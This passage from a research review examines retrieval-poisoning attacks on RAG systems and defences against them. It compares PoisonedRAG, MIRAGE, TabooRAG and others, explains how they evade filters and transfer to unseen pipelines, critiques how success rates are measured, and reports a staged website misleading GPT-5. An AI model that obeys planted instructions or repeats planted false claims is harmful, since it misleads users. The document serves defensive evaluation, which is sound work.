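A target's similarity measure can protect it by accident. With the dot product, a text can rank higher because its vector is longer, while cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of poisoning attacks included Phantom, which blocks questions containing a chosen phrase. The attack succeeded on 97% of NQ questions with the dot product and on none with cosine similarity.

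Cosine similarity would have protected the target from Phantom, but not from attacks in general. AgentPoison, which also tunes its text with the retriever's parameters, blocked 99% of questions under both similarity measures, and PoisonedRAG's attack success rate hardly changed. An attacker who expected cosine similarity could tune the vector's direction instead of its length.

Other unusual choices make the target easier to attack. On the expanded NQ collection, replacing the default retriever with AAR, which was adapted to work with many language models, raised the attack success rate of CorruptRAG's fixed template from 14% to 44%. Hybrid search, reranking and a different k helped some attacks and hurt others, so an operator cannot assume that an unusual pipeline is safer.

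### Six advanced frameworks

Zhang and colleagues planted documents written for an ordinary RAG system in six more elaborate ones:

- AAR changes only the retriever.
- SuRe drafts several candidate answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks the best supported.
- Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier to decide whether a question needs retrieval.
- IRCoT retrieves documents and drafts a response, then searches again if the response contains no answer.
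- RQRAG decides whether to retrieve, then splits the question into smaller ones.
- FLARE has the model answer from memory first, and retrieves only if the model gave that answer a low probability.

The table shows the results on NQ with GPT-4o-mini. The two instruction attacks pair the question with an explicit command, either to give the attacker's answer or to refuse. The last column is the share of correct answers under PoisonedRAG.

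| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Instruction to give a wrong answer | Instruction to refuse | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 62% | 88% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| AAR | 66% | 89% | 100% | 87% | 23% |
| SuRe | 48% | 63% | 67% | 47% | 34% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 55% | 83% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| IRCoT | 60% | 87% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| RQRAG | 70% | 73% | 71% | 2% | 26% |
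| FLARE | 11% | 12% | 4% | 2% | 65% |

All of the pipelines except FLARE retained most of the weakness to misleading attacks. IRCoT's extra searches gave almost no protection, probably because a planted document supplies an answer at once and the search loop then stops.

RQRAG almost never obeyed the instruction to refuse, but only 59% of its answers under that attack were correct. The ordinary system answered 99% of the same questions correctly without an attack. Most of RQRAG's other answers must have been wrong without being refusals, so the attack, the framework or both caused errors that the ASR does not measure.

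Unlike these documents, *KidnapRAG* was designed to attack systems that search in several steps. In these systems, each search can depend on what the model has already read, so a planted document may influence the next query as well as the final answer. Results from attacks written for a single search may therefore understate the risk to them.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted PoisonedRAG to systems that retrieve images with text, where its ASR was 66–85% across six models, and to agents that retrieve past solutions, where its ASR was 25–67% across seven. They rewrote the attack for each kind of system, so these results show that the systems are vulnerable but do not measure transfer.

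### Skipping retrieval

A planted document cannot influence an answer if the system never retrieves it. Across the benchmark's seven misleading attacks on NQ, the attack success rate was 4% to 12% with FLARE and 51% to 97% with the ordinary system.

FLARE probably retrieved so rarely that GPT-4o-mini answered mostly from memory. If the instruction to give a wrong answer still worked 94% of the time when FLARE retrieved, an ASR of 4% means it retrieved for only about 4% of questions. The same calculation for PoisonedRAG gives 18%. These estimates are rough because FLARE may search with different words and the model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by accident.

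That would explain the loss of accuracy. FLARE answered 64–68% of questions correctly under the misleading attacks. Even if every successful attack had replaced a correct answer, counting those answers as correct would raise its accuracy only to 69–76%, below the 82% the ordinary system reached without an attack.

FLARE can do worse than an unprotected system under attack. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 correct texts per question to the NQ collection, the unprotected system answered 89% of questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, and the attack succeeded on 3%. FLARE answered 77% correctly. But adding correct texts is hard to use as a general defence, because the operator has to know which questions need them and what the right answers are.

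Adaptive-RAG can also skip retrieval, but it barely reduced the ASR. Its classifier uses only the question as input and seems to have sent nearly every question to retrieval, whereas FLARE checks the model's confidence in an actual answer. An option to skip retrieval therefore protects the target only if the system uses it often.

None of the attacks in this test were designed with FLARE in mind. NQ questions cover facts that a language model may well have learned in training. Operators often use RAG for recent events or private records, which the model cannot have learned. On questions about these, FLARE must retrieve or risk a confident wrong answer, so an attacker who chose them would probably lose much less effectiveness than these results suggest.

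### Using the model's own knowledge

Some defences always retrieve but let the model override the documents. InstructRAG's reasoning step has the model answer from its own knowledge if the retrieved texts are not useful. AstuteRAG has the model write down its own knowledge, then merge that with the retrieved texts. The table compares these two with five other defences on NQ.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Instruction to give a wrong answer | Instruction to refuse | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
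|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 88% | 25% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 7% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 8% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 53% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 68% |

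InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the forced refusals but had little effect on PoisonedRAG. A likely reason is that an instruction to refuse supplies no competing answer, so the model can still answer from its training, whereas a false passage supplies an answer that the model often gives instead.

RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately, then builds a final answer from the keywords that recur. This should work best when most documents are genuine. In these tests, planted texts filled nearly the whole context, so it is surprising that PoisonedRAG's ASR fell to 31%. But only 43% of answers were correct, and about a quarter were neither correct nor the attacker's.

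### Rewording questions and documents

Rewording the question before retrieval is meant to stop it from matching the planted document. In the benchmark, this had no effect on PoisonedRAG, but Hu and colleagues found that earlier attacks lost 40–50% of their success on reworded questions. The number of planted texts may explain the difference. The benchmark's attackers planted enough texts to fill the context, so several could go unretrieved without changing the answer. The default attack in the Confundo tests used one text.

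Confundo was trained on paraphrased questions, so its evaluation is one of the few that test a defence against an attacker who expected it. With Llama3-8B as the generator, Hu and colleagues measured an ASR of 88% without a defence, 81% with paraphrased questions, 76% with paraphrased documents and 73% with both. With Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the surrogate, paraphrasing both lowered the ASR only from 88% to 83%.

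Rewording a document can break up an unusual string, but a faithful rewording keeps the false claim, so this defence offers limited protection against attacks written as ordinary prose. It also adds language-model computation for each question and may blur details such as dates and figures. The reported results cover attack success but not the effect on correct answers when there is no attack.

Li and colleagues found that rewording the question lowered TabooRAG's ASR against GPT-5.2 from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS-MARCO, but changed it by only about two points on NQ and one on HotpotQA. Competition for places in the top five was strongest on MS-MARCO, so a slightly weaker match may have been enough to push the attacker's document out.

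Users already provide some of the protection that rewriting queries offers, because they seldom phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Most experiments start from the attacker's exact wording, so any mismatch comes from the rewrite. Operators whose users vary their wording may gain less from rewriting queries than the experimental results indicate.

#### Rewriting in conversations

Chat systems often rewrite the latest question using the earlier conversation, for reasons unrelated to security. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with five-turn conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, the retrieval score for PoisonedRAG's documents fell from 0.96 to 0.65, and its ASR fell roughly in proportion, from 62% to 44%.

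The instruction to give a wrong answer fell much further, from 94% to 17%, although its retrieval score was still 0.52. The instruction names the original question, so the model may not have applied it to the rewritten one. An attacker who expected conversations could word the instruction more broadly.

The ASRs for blocking attacks in conversations are less reliable because they include many failures that the planted documents did not cause. The retriever returned none of Phantom's documents, yet GPT-4o-mini still refused 20% of those questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 73%. Something else caused these refusals, such as the rewriting or the trigger phrases in the questions.

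### Screening documents

Screening new documents before they enter the index avoids repeating the work for every question. Li and colleagues tested this with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that looks for injected instructions. With the filter, the TabooRAG attack's success rate averaged 62.1% across three datasets and nine models, only about four points lower than without it. The strongest of the five other attacks for each combination of dataset and model averaged 37.1%.

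The filter was very effective against attacks that contain instructions. On HotpotQA, WDoS's success rate fell from an average of 95% to 4%. WDoS was not rewritten to get past the filter, so the drop shows only that the filter stops that version of the attack. TabooRAG avoids instructions by design, so using the filter against it tests the defense against an attacker who expected an injection filter.

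Li and colleagues screened only new uploads, not the existing collection. This isolates the filter's effect on the attack but does not show how many legitimate uploads the filter would reject.

They also tested six defences on TabooRAG with GPT-5.2 as the generator. The figures are ASRs.

| Defence | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
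| Prompt-Guard on retrieved passages | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Check that passages fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Plausibility check on uploads | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier on uploads | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded three to seven percentage points more often when Prompt-Guard screened retrieved passages than when it screened uploads. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference probably arose because screening retrieved passages also removed genuine ones from the context, leaving less evidence against the planted document.

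Checking whether a passage fits the question may not stop the attack, because the attacker has already made the planted document relevant. Checking the refusal a second time also did little, because the document contains a plausible safety reason for refusing, which can also pass the second check.

The fake-news classifier lowered the attack success rate by about 23 points on NQ but by only one on MS-MARCO. Li and colleagues suggest that documents written for MS-MARCO's varied web searches look less like news. TabooRAG was not tuned against this classifier, so the NQ result may overstate the protection an operator would get.

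Perplexity filters look for unnatural text. Jamming's strings have much higher perplexity than ordinary passages, but the benchmark's filter still missed many of them, with reported miss rates across the five original collections ranging from 37% on MS-MARCO to 81% on NQ. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable threshold is hard to set because a large collection contains so many kinds of text. Their filter removed almost no genuine text from the NQ contexts, and a stricter threshold might have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. A stricter threshold would not help against Confundo, whose text had an average perplexity of 13, below the 23 that Hu and colleagues measured for the Harry Potter collection.

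### Comparing the retrieved documents

Documents planted for the same question tend to resemble one another, and GuardRAG uses this similarity to find them. TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts into clusters and removes suspicious ones. The model then answers from the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

TrustRAG had the best results in the benchmark's comparison of defences, but it also removed many genuine texts. Its reported false-positive rate on NQ was only 1–10% under misleading attacks, but this is hard to interpret because the contexts contained few genuine texts and questions with none appear to count as zero. The results under the Phantom attack give a better estimate, because Phantom's documents never reached the context and every text TrustRAG removed was therefore genuine. TrustRAG removed 26% of the texts on NQ and 50% on MS-MARCO under this attack.

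The rate rose to 78–98% under misleading attacks on the medium-sized expansion of NQ. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often discarded all five texts even when all were genuine. This test is unusually harsh because a language model wrote the added texts and each begins with the question, much like PoisonedRAG's documents. But genuine documents can also resemble one another in practice, such as when several news sites reprint the same report.

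A defense can do more harm than good. PoisonedRAG was tested on a version of SQuAD, another set of questions, with 30 correct texts added per question. Under this attack, the system answered 89% of questions correctly without a defense and 53% with TrustRAG. The ASR was also slightly higher with TrustRAG.

On the original NQ collection, TrustRAG's accuracy under misleading attacks was 68–72%, close to FLARE's 64–68%. Both fall back on what the model learned in training, FLARE by skipping retrieval and TrustRAG by discarding retrieved texts. Running GPT-4o-mini without documents would show how much of their accuracy comes from that training and how much from detecting or avoiding attacks.

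#### One planted document or five

The benchmark's attackers planted several documents per question, which favors TrustRAG. Like TRACE, TrustRAG would probably do worse against an attack that plants only one.

Dahal and Xiong found the opposite problem in the detectors they tested, which failed when the attacker planted five passages. Their removal experiments suggest one possible reason. A single planted passage was usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so if a detector removes one of the five, the other four can keep the answer wrong, and no individual passage looks responsible.

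An attacker who knows which kind of detector the operator uses could therefore choose the number of documents to evade it. Testing each detector with one document and with five would be a simple first check. An operator could also combine the two kinds, though their false alarms would add up.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A guard trained on examples of attacks may do better than a general filter. One guard, fine-tuned on only 104 queries, had an average F1 score of 96.9% on data in which half the cases were attacks. Attacks are likely to be much rarer in a deployed system.

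Let π be the share of questions under attack, t the share of attacks the guard catches and f the share of harmless questions it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

precision = π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

An F1 score of 96.9% on balanced data is consistent with t = 96.9% and f = 3.1%. If one question in a thousand is under attack, the guard would raise about 32 false alarms for every correct one, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, f would have to be about 0.1%.

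The F1 score alone does not determine f, which could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. A guard that caught 94% of attacks and raised no false alarms would have the same score and be far more useful. Operators therefore need the false-alarm rate on their own ordinary traffic and results on kinds of attack missing from the training data.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it refuses to answer, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would block about 31 in every thousand harmless questions, and such refusals are what a blocking attack tries to cause. Removing only the flagged passage would usually do less harm, if the remaining passages still contain the answer.

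## How much do transfer experiments say about practical risk?

Transfer experiments are good evidence that an attacker can influence a system they have never seen, but they don't reliably measure how often an attacker would succeed in practice. They begin with the poisoned document already in the index, and most assume that the attacker knows the user's question. Their success rates also depend on scoring choices that differ from paper to paper.

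### Two readings of the evidence

Published rates may overstate the risk because the tests leave out parts of a real pipeline. PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 88% to 13% when the target chunked and reranked its documents, and its blocking version mostly failed once the context held the correct evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, black-box PoisonedRAG misled the system on 62% of NQ questions, compared with 97% in the original tests. They attribute the gap mainly to using a different language model, since PaLM 2, which Zou and colleagues used, is no longer available. BadRAG and Phantom also fell short of their published results, despite what Zhang and colleagues call a faithful reproduction.

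On the other reading, these failures make systems look safer than they are. Hu and colleagues warn that an operator who tests a system with a weak attack may wrongly conclude that it is safe. One of their experiments tried to make answers to controversial questions more negative. Two earlier attacks designed for this purpose raised the share of negative answers from 6% to at most 10%, while Confundo raised it to 60%.

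Both readings can be right, because they describe different attacks. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind TRACE, tested several attacks against the same target, with one planted document each. The paper's own attack, also called MIRAGE, was tuned on a different retriever and language model from the target's. The table gives the share of 1,000 questions on which each attack succeeded.

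| Attack | BioASQ (biomedical papers) | FinQA (financial reports) | TiEBe (news events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The RAG Paradox | 25% | 77% | 48% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 39% | 83% | 54% |
| MIRAGE | 59% | 96% | 75% |

An operator who tested the BioASQ system with GCG would have found no risk, and one who used PoisonedRAG would have underestimated it by a third. GCG failed partly because this version tunes a string only to produce the answer, not to be retrieved. The MIRAGE result is better evidence that tuning can transfer. Without access to the target, the minimal version of the attack succeeded on 24% of BioASQ questions and the complete version on 59%.

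### Getting a document into the index

All these experiments put the poisoned document in the index by hand. If a is the chance that a real attacker gets a document indexed, and this chance is unrelated to how well the document works, then

chance of success per attempt = a × ASR

Suppose a = 5% and the ASR is 60%. Each attempt then succeeds 3% of the time. But an attacker who publishes 20 documents on unrelated sites has a 64% chance of getting at least one indexed, so a low value of a gives less protection when attempts are easy to repeat.

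The value of a depends far more on the system than on the attack. A search assistant that crawls the open web may index almost anything, while a company's document store may admit files only from employees. Zhang and colleagues assume, based on earlier techniques for poisoning web training data, that the attacker can edit a public source such as Wikipedia. Unlike with training data, an operator can remove a bad document from a retrieval index as soon as someone reports it. The experiments measure success at a single moment, so they do not show how long a planted document would last.

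Screening the text is unlikely to lower a by much when poisoned documents are well written. In a test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, judging the text alone, caught all of the poisoned documents made by GCG but only 2.6% of those made by MIRAGE. Checking who published a document, or who has permission to upload one, could stop poisoned documents whose text looks normal.

### Guessing what the user will ask

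Ten of the 13 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark assume that the attacker knows the question. The other three work on many questions, but only those that contain a chosen trigger phrase.

Hu and colleagues report that rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success by 7% and that of four earlier attacks by 40–50%, but the first figure is probably in percentage points and the second relative. Confundo's loss matches the seven-point drop, from 88% to 81%, in their test of paraphrasing as a defence. A loss of 40 to 50 points would have cut AuthChain's ASR from 54% to 4–14%, whereas Hu and colleagues write elsewhere that rewording can halve an attack's effectiveness. If the larger figures are relative, AuthChain kept an ASR of roughly 27–32%, and Confundo still had a large advantage because it lost only about 8% of its successes.

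The test is easier for the attack than real use, because the reworded questions keep the original meaning, like the paraphrases in Confundo's training. Real users may leave out a name, combine two questions or refer back to an earlier message. PoisonedRAG lost over a quarter of its successes in Zhang and colleagues' five-turn conversations.

Hu and colleagues also tested Confundo on questions that were not in its training set. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the ASR was 83% for training questions and 74% for new ones. A version trained only on Harry Potter questions did slightly better on the new NewsQA questions, at 78%. This reduces the attacker's work, because one trained model can write documents for many questions. The attacker still needs to know the question, because the model needs it to produce the document.

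MIRAGE does remove that need. The attacker starts from a genuine document and has a language model write questions that six kinds of reader, from a complete beginner to a data analyst, might ask about it. The attacker then rewrites the document to match these invented questions and include a false claim. A surrogate retriever and a surrogate language model score each revision. Chen and colleagues kept the datasets' real questions out of this process and used them only to test the finished documents.

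The attacker in the table above still knows which fact the question will ask about. In a harder version of the test, the attacker knew only which document the question would come from and had to alter many of that document's claims at once.

| Attack | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 9% | 17% | 12% |
| MIRAGE | 19% | 17% | 16% |

MIRAGE lost at least two thirds of its successes on every dataset. Retrieval explains much of this loss on BioASQ and FinQA, where the share of planted documents that reached the top five fell to about 40%. On TiEBe the retriever still returned 90% of them, but they seldom changed the answer. Some questions may have been about details the attacker had not changed, so failing to predict the question may not be the only cause of the drop.

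Knowing a question's exact wording therefore seems to matter less than knowing its subject. When Chen and colleagues reworded the test questions, MIRAGE's success on BioASQ, with the fact known, fell only from 59% to 56%. PoisonedRAG's fell from 39% to 38%, a much smaller loss than Hu and colleagues found for the earlier attacks they tested. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had given PoisonedRAG the invented questions instead of the real ones, so its documents didn't exactly match the real questions even before the rewording.

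An attacker with one goal can choose which fact to target and wait for someone to ask about it. The harm depends on how many people ask, which the attack success rate (ASR) does not measure.

### Which documents does the poison compete with?

Most of the experiments use public benchmark collections, which can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most NQ questions, the retriever returns only one passage with the correct answer. PoisonedRAG mostly failed once they added more correct passages. A news archive with twenty reports of the same event may resemble the expanded collection, while a company with a single page on its travel policy may be closer to the original or even easier to attack.

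Chen and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks contain unrealistically short documents, so they used TiEBe, whose documents average about 8,300 characters, compared with 470 for NQ passages. But TiEBe has only about 3,100 documents and NQ has 2.7 million, so a planted document competes with far fewer others. The reported set-up suggests that the system also indexed these long documents whole, which avoids the problem of chunking.

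MIRAGE's attacker also starts with the genuine document that the target uses as its source for the correct answer. Having that document is realistic if it is a public web page, but much less so if it is an internal file.

The choice of benchmark alone can change the measured attack success rate considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the rate for black-box PoisonedRAG ranged from 62% on NQ to 91% on SQuAD, with the same retriever, language model and number of retrieved texts.

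### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Researchers differ on what to count in the numerator and denominator of an ASR. The table shows the rules used in five sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Planted documents per question | Questions counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | All those selected | The reply contains the attacker's answer |
| TabooRAG | 1 | Those the system answers without an attack | The retriever returns the document and the system gives no answer |
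| Confundo | 1 | All those tested | The reply contains the attacker's answer |
| Benchmark of 13 attacks | Apparently 5 | Those that do not produce the attacker's answer without an attack | A language model judges the reply |
| MIRAGE | 1 | Those for which the retriever returns the document | A language model judges the reply to be wrong and in line with the planted text |

Dahal and Xiong's data show how much these rules matter. In their HotpotQA test with one planted passage, 60 of the 100 replies contained the attacker's answer, compared with 17 before the attack. For 46 questions, the attacker's answer appeared only after the attack. Excluding the original 17 questions in advance, as Zhang and colleagues do, would have made the ASR 46 out of 83, or 55%. Only 35 replies endorsed the attacker's answer.

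The same attack on the same system can therefore have an ASR of 60%, 55%, 46% or 35%. Planting five passages instead of one raises the 60% figure to 96%. These choices alone could easily produce a 20-point gap between two papers' results.

Automatic judges add their own errors. When Chen and colleagues scored MIRAGE's BioASQ replies, a large language model gave a success rate of 78%, while an older kind of model that tests whether one text implies another gave 10%. Human labels on TiEBe agreed much more closely with the large language model, so the lower figure is probably wrong. Dahal and Xiong's judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 replies it gave a definite verdict on, but it was uncertain about another 26. A study that counts uncertain replies as failures would report a lower success rate than one that leaves them out.

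The choice of which questions to count can even change the apparent effect of a setting. Chen and colleagues raised k from 5 to 20 on BioASQ and describe a general decline in attack performance. Their ASR counts only the questions for which the retriever returned the planted document. Multiplying it by the retrieval rate gives the success rate over all questions, shown in the last column below. The MIRAGE results in the earlier tables use the same calculation.

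| k | Planted document retrieved | Reported ASR | Share of all questions misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

The reported ASR falls by 15 points, but the attacker misleads almost exactly the same number of users because the gain in recall offsets the loss in persuasiveness. The last column is the relevant one for an operator who wants to know whether retrieving more documents would protect users.

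Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers because every attack is tested on the same questions and scored by the same judge. They can still favor the paper's own attack. Chen and colleagues had to adapt the other attacks to a setting in which the attacker doesn't know the question, and their inventors might have adapted them better.

### When several settings change at once

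A real target differs from the surrogate in several ways at once, while most studies change one setting at a time. Multiplying their results to estimate the combined effect assumes that the effects are independent. Under that assumption, an attack that keeps 75% of its successes with a new retriever and 75% with a new prompt template would keep about 56% with both.

Suppose an attack works on 80 of 100 questions when the target matches the surrogate. Changing only the retriever loses 20 of these successes, and changing only the template also loses 20. These two results don't determine how many successes remain when both change, because that depends on which questions fail.

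| Questions lost | Successes left after both changes |
|---|---|
| The same 20 each time | 60 |
| Two unrelated sets of 20, with five questions in common | 45 |
| Two entirely different sets of 20 | 40 |
| Two different sets of 20, plus 15 questions that fail only when both settings change | 25 |

Multiplication gives 45, which is correct only in the second row. The first row is plausible if some questions are harder to attack, for instance because the model reliably answers them correctly without retrieval. The last row could occur if the new retriever finds a gold document that influences the model's answer under the new template but not the old one. The two separate experiments would give the same results in all four cases.

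Two changes that each help the attacker can also fail to help when combined. In Li and colleagues' tests, hybrid search and the BGE reranker each raised TabooRAG's ASR when added alone. If the two gains multiplied, a system with both would have an ASR of 86%, but the measured ASR was 75.9%, slightly below the rate with neither.

Few experiments change several parts of the system at once. The 432-configuration study by Pereira and colleagues does, but its documents were not tuned on a surrogate. MIRAGE's main test is closer to what an attacker would face, because the retriever, the language model, the question's wording and most of the competing documents all differ from those used in tuning. However, Chen and colleagues do not report how often MIRAGE's finished documents succeeded on the surrogate, so their 59% result on BioASQ does not show how much less effective the attack was after transfer.

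Hu and colleagues tested Confundo against each change separately. A stricter test would combine an unseen retriever, an unseen language model, a different chunk size and reworded questions. Given the separate results, Confundo would probably still work on some questions in that test, but those results aren't enough to estimate how many.

### Tests on live systems

In many of these experiments, researchers connect a commercial language model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, to their own retriever and document collection. The results therefore provide some evidence about the model but very little about the company's search product, which has its own crawler, ranking, filters and instructions. Outsiders cannot inspect most of these components.

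Chen and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model that can search the web. They built a website that imitated a small news outlet and used it to publish documents made with MIRAGE. They then added the page's address to the search results the model could choose from.

One question was about US sanctions. The model's answer repeated the staged site's false account of the legal basis for the sanctions and cited the site alongside established sources, although the US Treasury's own page was available. The other question was about a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters reported that five passengers were injured, but the planted page claimed that nobody on board was hurt. GPT-5's answer noted the conflict but gave more weight to the planted page on the grounds that it cited official documents, although those documents did not exist.

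This shows that a commercial model could accept a false claim from an unknown website even when its context included better sources. It does not show that an attacker could have got the page retrieved, because Chen and colleagues put it in the context themselves to test the model's judgment of sources separately from the search engine's ranking. In the terms used for the research systems, they tested success given retrieval and set attack recall to one.

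Two examples also cannot provide a success rate. Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions they tried or how often the model rejected the planted page. A fuller test would ask each of many questions with the planted page, with an ordinary page from an equally unknown site, and with neither. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may weigh unknown sources differently.

Planting false documents in a public index could mislead real users, so researchers have good reason to be careful. Chen and colleagues used a site they controlled and took it offline afterwards. Operators can avoid this risk by copying their own index, adding poisoned documents to the copy and running the complete production pipeline on it. This would test everything except the attacker's ability to get a document indexed. Measuring how often attackers try to do that, and how often they succeed, would require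 incident records and logs instead of experiments.

### What a transfer test should report

A useful report would follow the planted documents through the target and count how many remain in one chunk, how many the retriever returns, how many the reranker keeps, and how many replies endorse the attacker's claim. With these counts, a reader can calculate an ASR using any of them as the denominator and see where a different pipeline might change the result. Yin and colleagues' study of product listings comes closest to reporting them all.

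The report also needs a baseline without the attack. Dahal and Xiong save four replies to every question, from a clean and a poisoned collection, each with and without a defence. The same design would suit transfer if the surrogate and the target took the place of the two defence conditions. Let s and t be the shares of questions for which the surrogate and the target give the attacker's answer, with subscripts for the poisoned and clean collections. Then

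transfer loss = (s_poisoned − s_clean) − (t_poisoned − t_clean)

For example, suppose the surrogate gives the attacker's answer to 90% of questions under attack and 5% without one, while the target gives it to 60% and 17%, respectively. The two systems differ by 30 points under attack, but the attack's effect, meaning the increase over the rate without an attack, falls by 42 points, from 85 to 43.

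The report should include all four rates because the combined figure can mislead. In one of Dahal and Xiong's tests, the combined figure improved by 12 points with a defence, even though the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies both with and without it. The whole improvement came from the defence making the attacker's answer more common in the clean collection.

A removal test like Dahal and Xiong's can confirm that the planted text caused the answer to change. Their test confirmed this for 45 of the 46 HotpotQA questions on which a single planted passage introduced the attacker's answer.

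Researchers should state which of the target's components the attacker used to tune the attack. They should put results on retrievers from the training set in a separate column from results on new ones. At least one target should differ from the surrogate in every component, and the attacker should finalise the documents before seeing any results from that target. Otherwise the researchers may adjust the attack to suit it, perhaps without intending to.

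Finally, transfer results should include a measure of uncertainty. With 60 successes in 100 questions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, which is too wide to distinguish many of the attacks that papers rank. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times and found little variation, but repeating the same 100 questions does not show how the attack would perform on other questions.

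In a comparison of two settings, the results for individual questions matter more than the totals. Suppose the ASR falls by seven points on 100 questions. If seven successes became failures and nothing else changed, a sign test gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided. If twelve successes became failures and five failures became successes, the drop is the same, but the probability is about 14%.

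Questions can also share planted documents. Dahal and Xiong planted passages for ten questions at a time, so a passage written for one question could affect another in its group. They calculated intervals for the defences' effects by resampling whole groups, because treating the questions as independent could have made the intervals too narrow.
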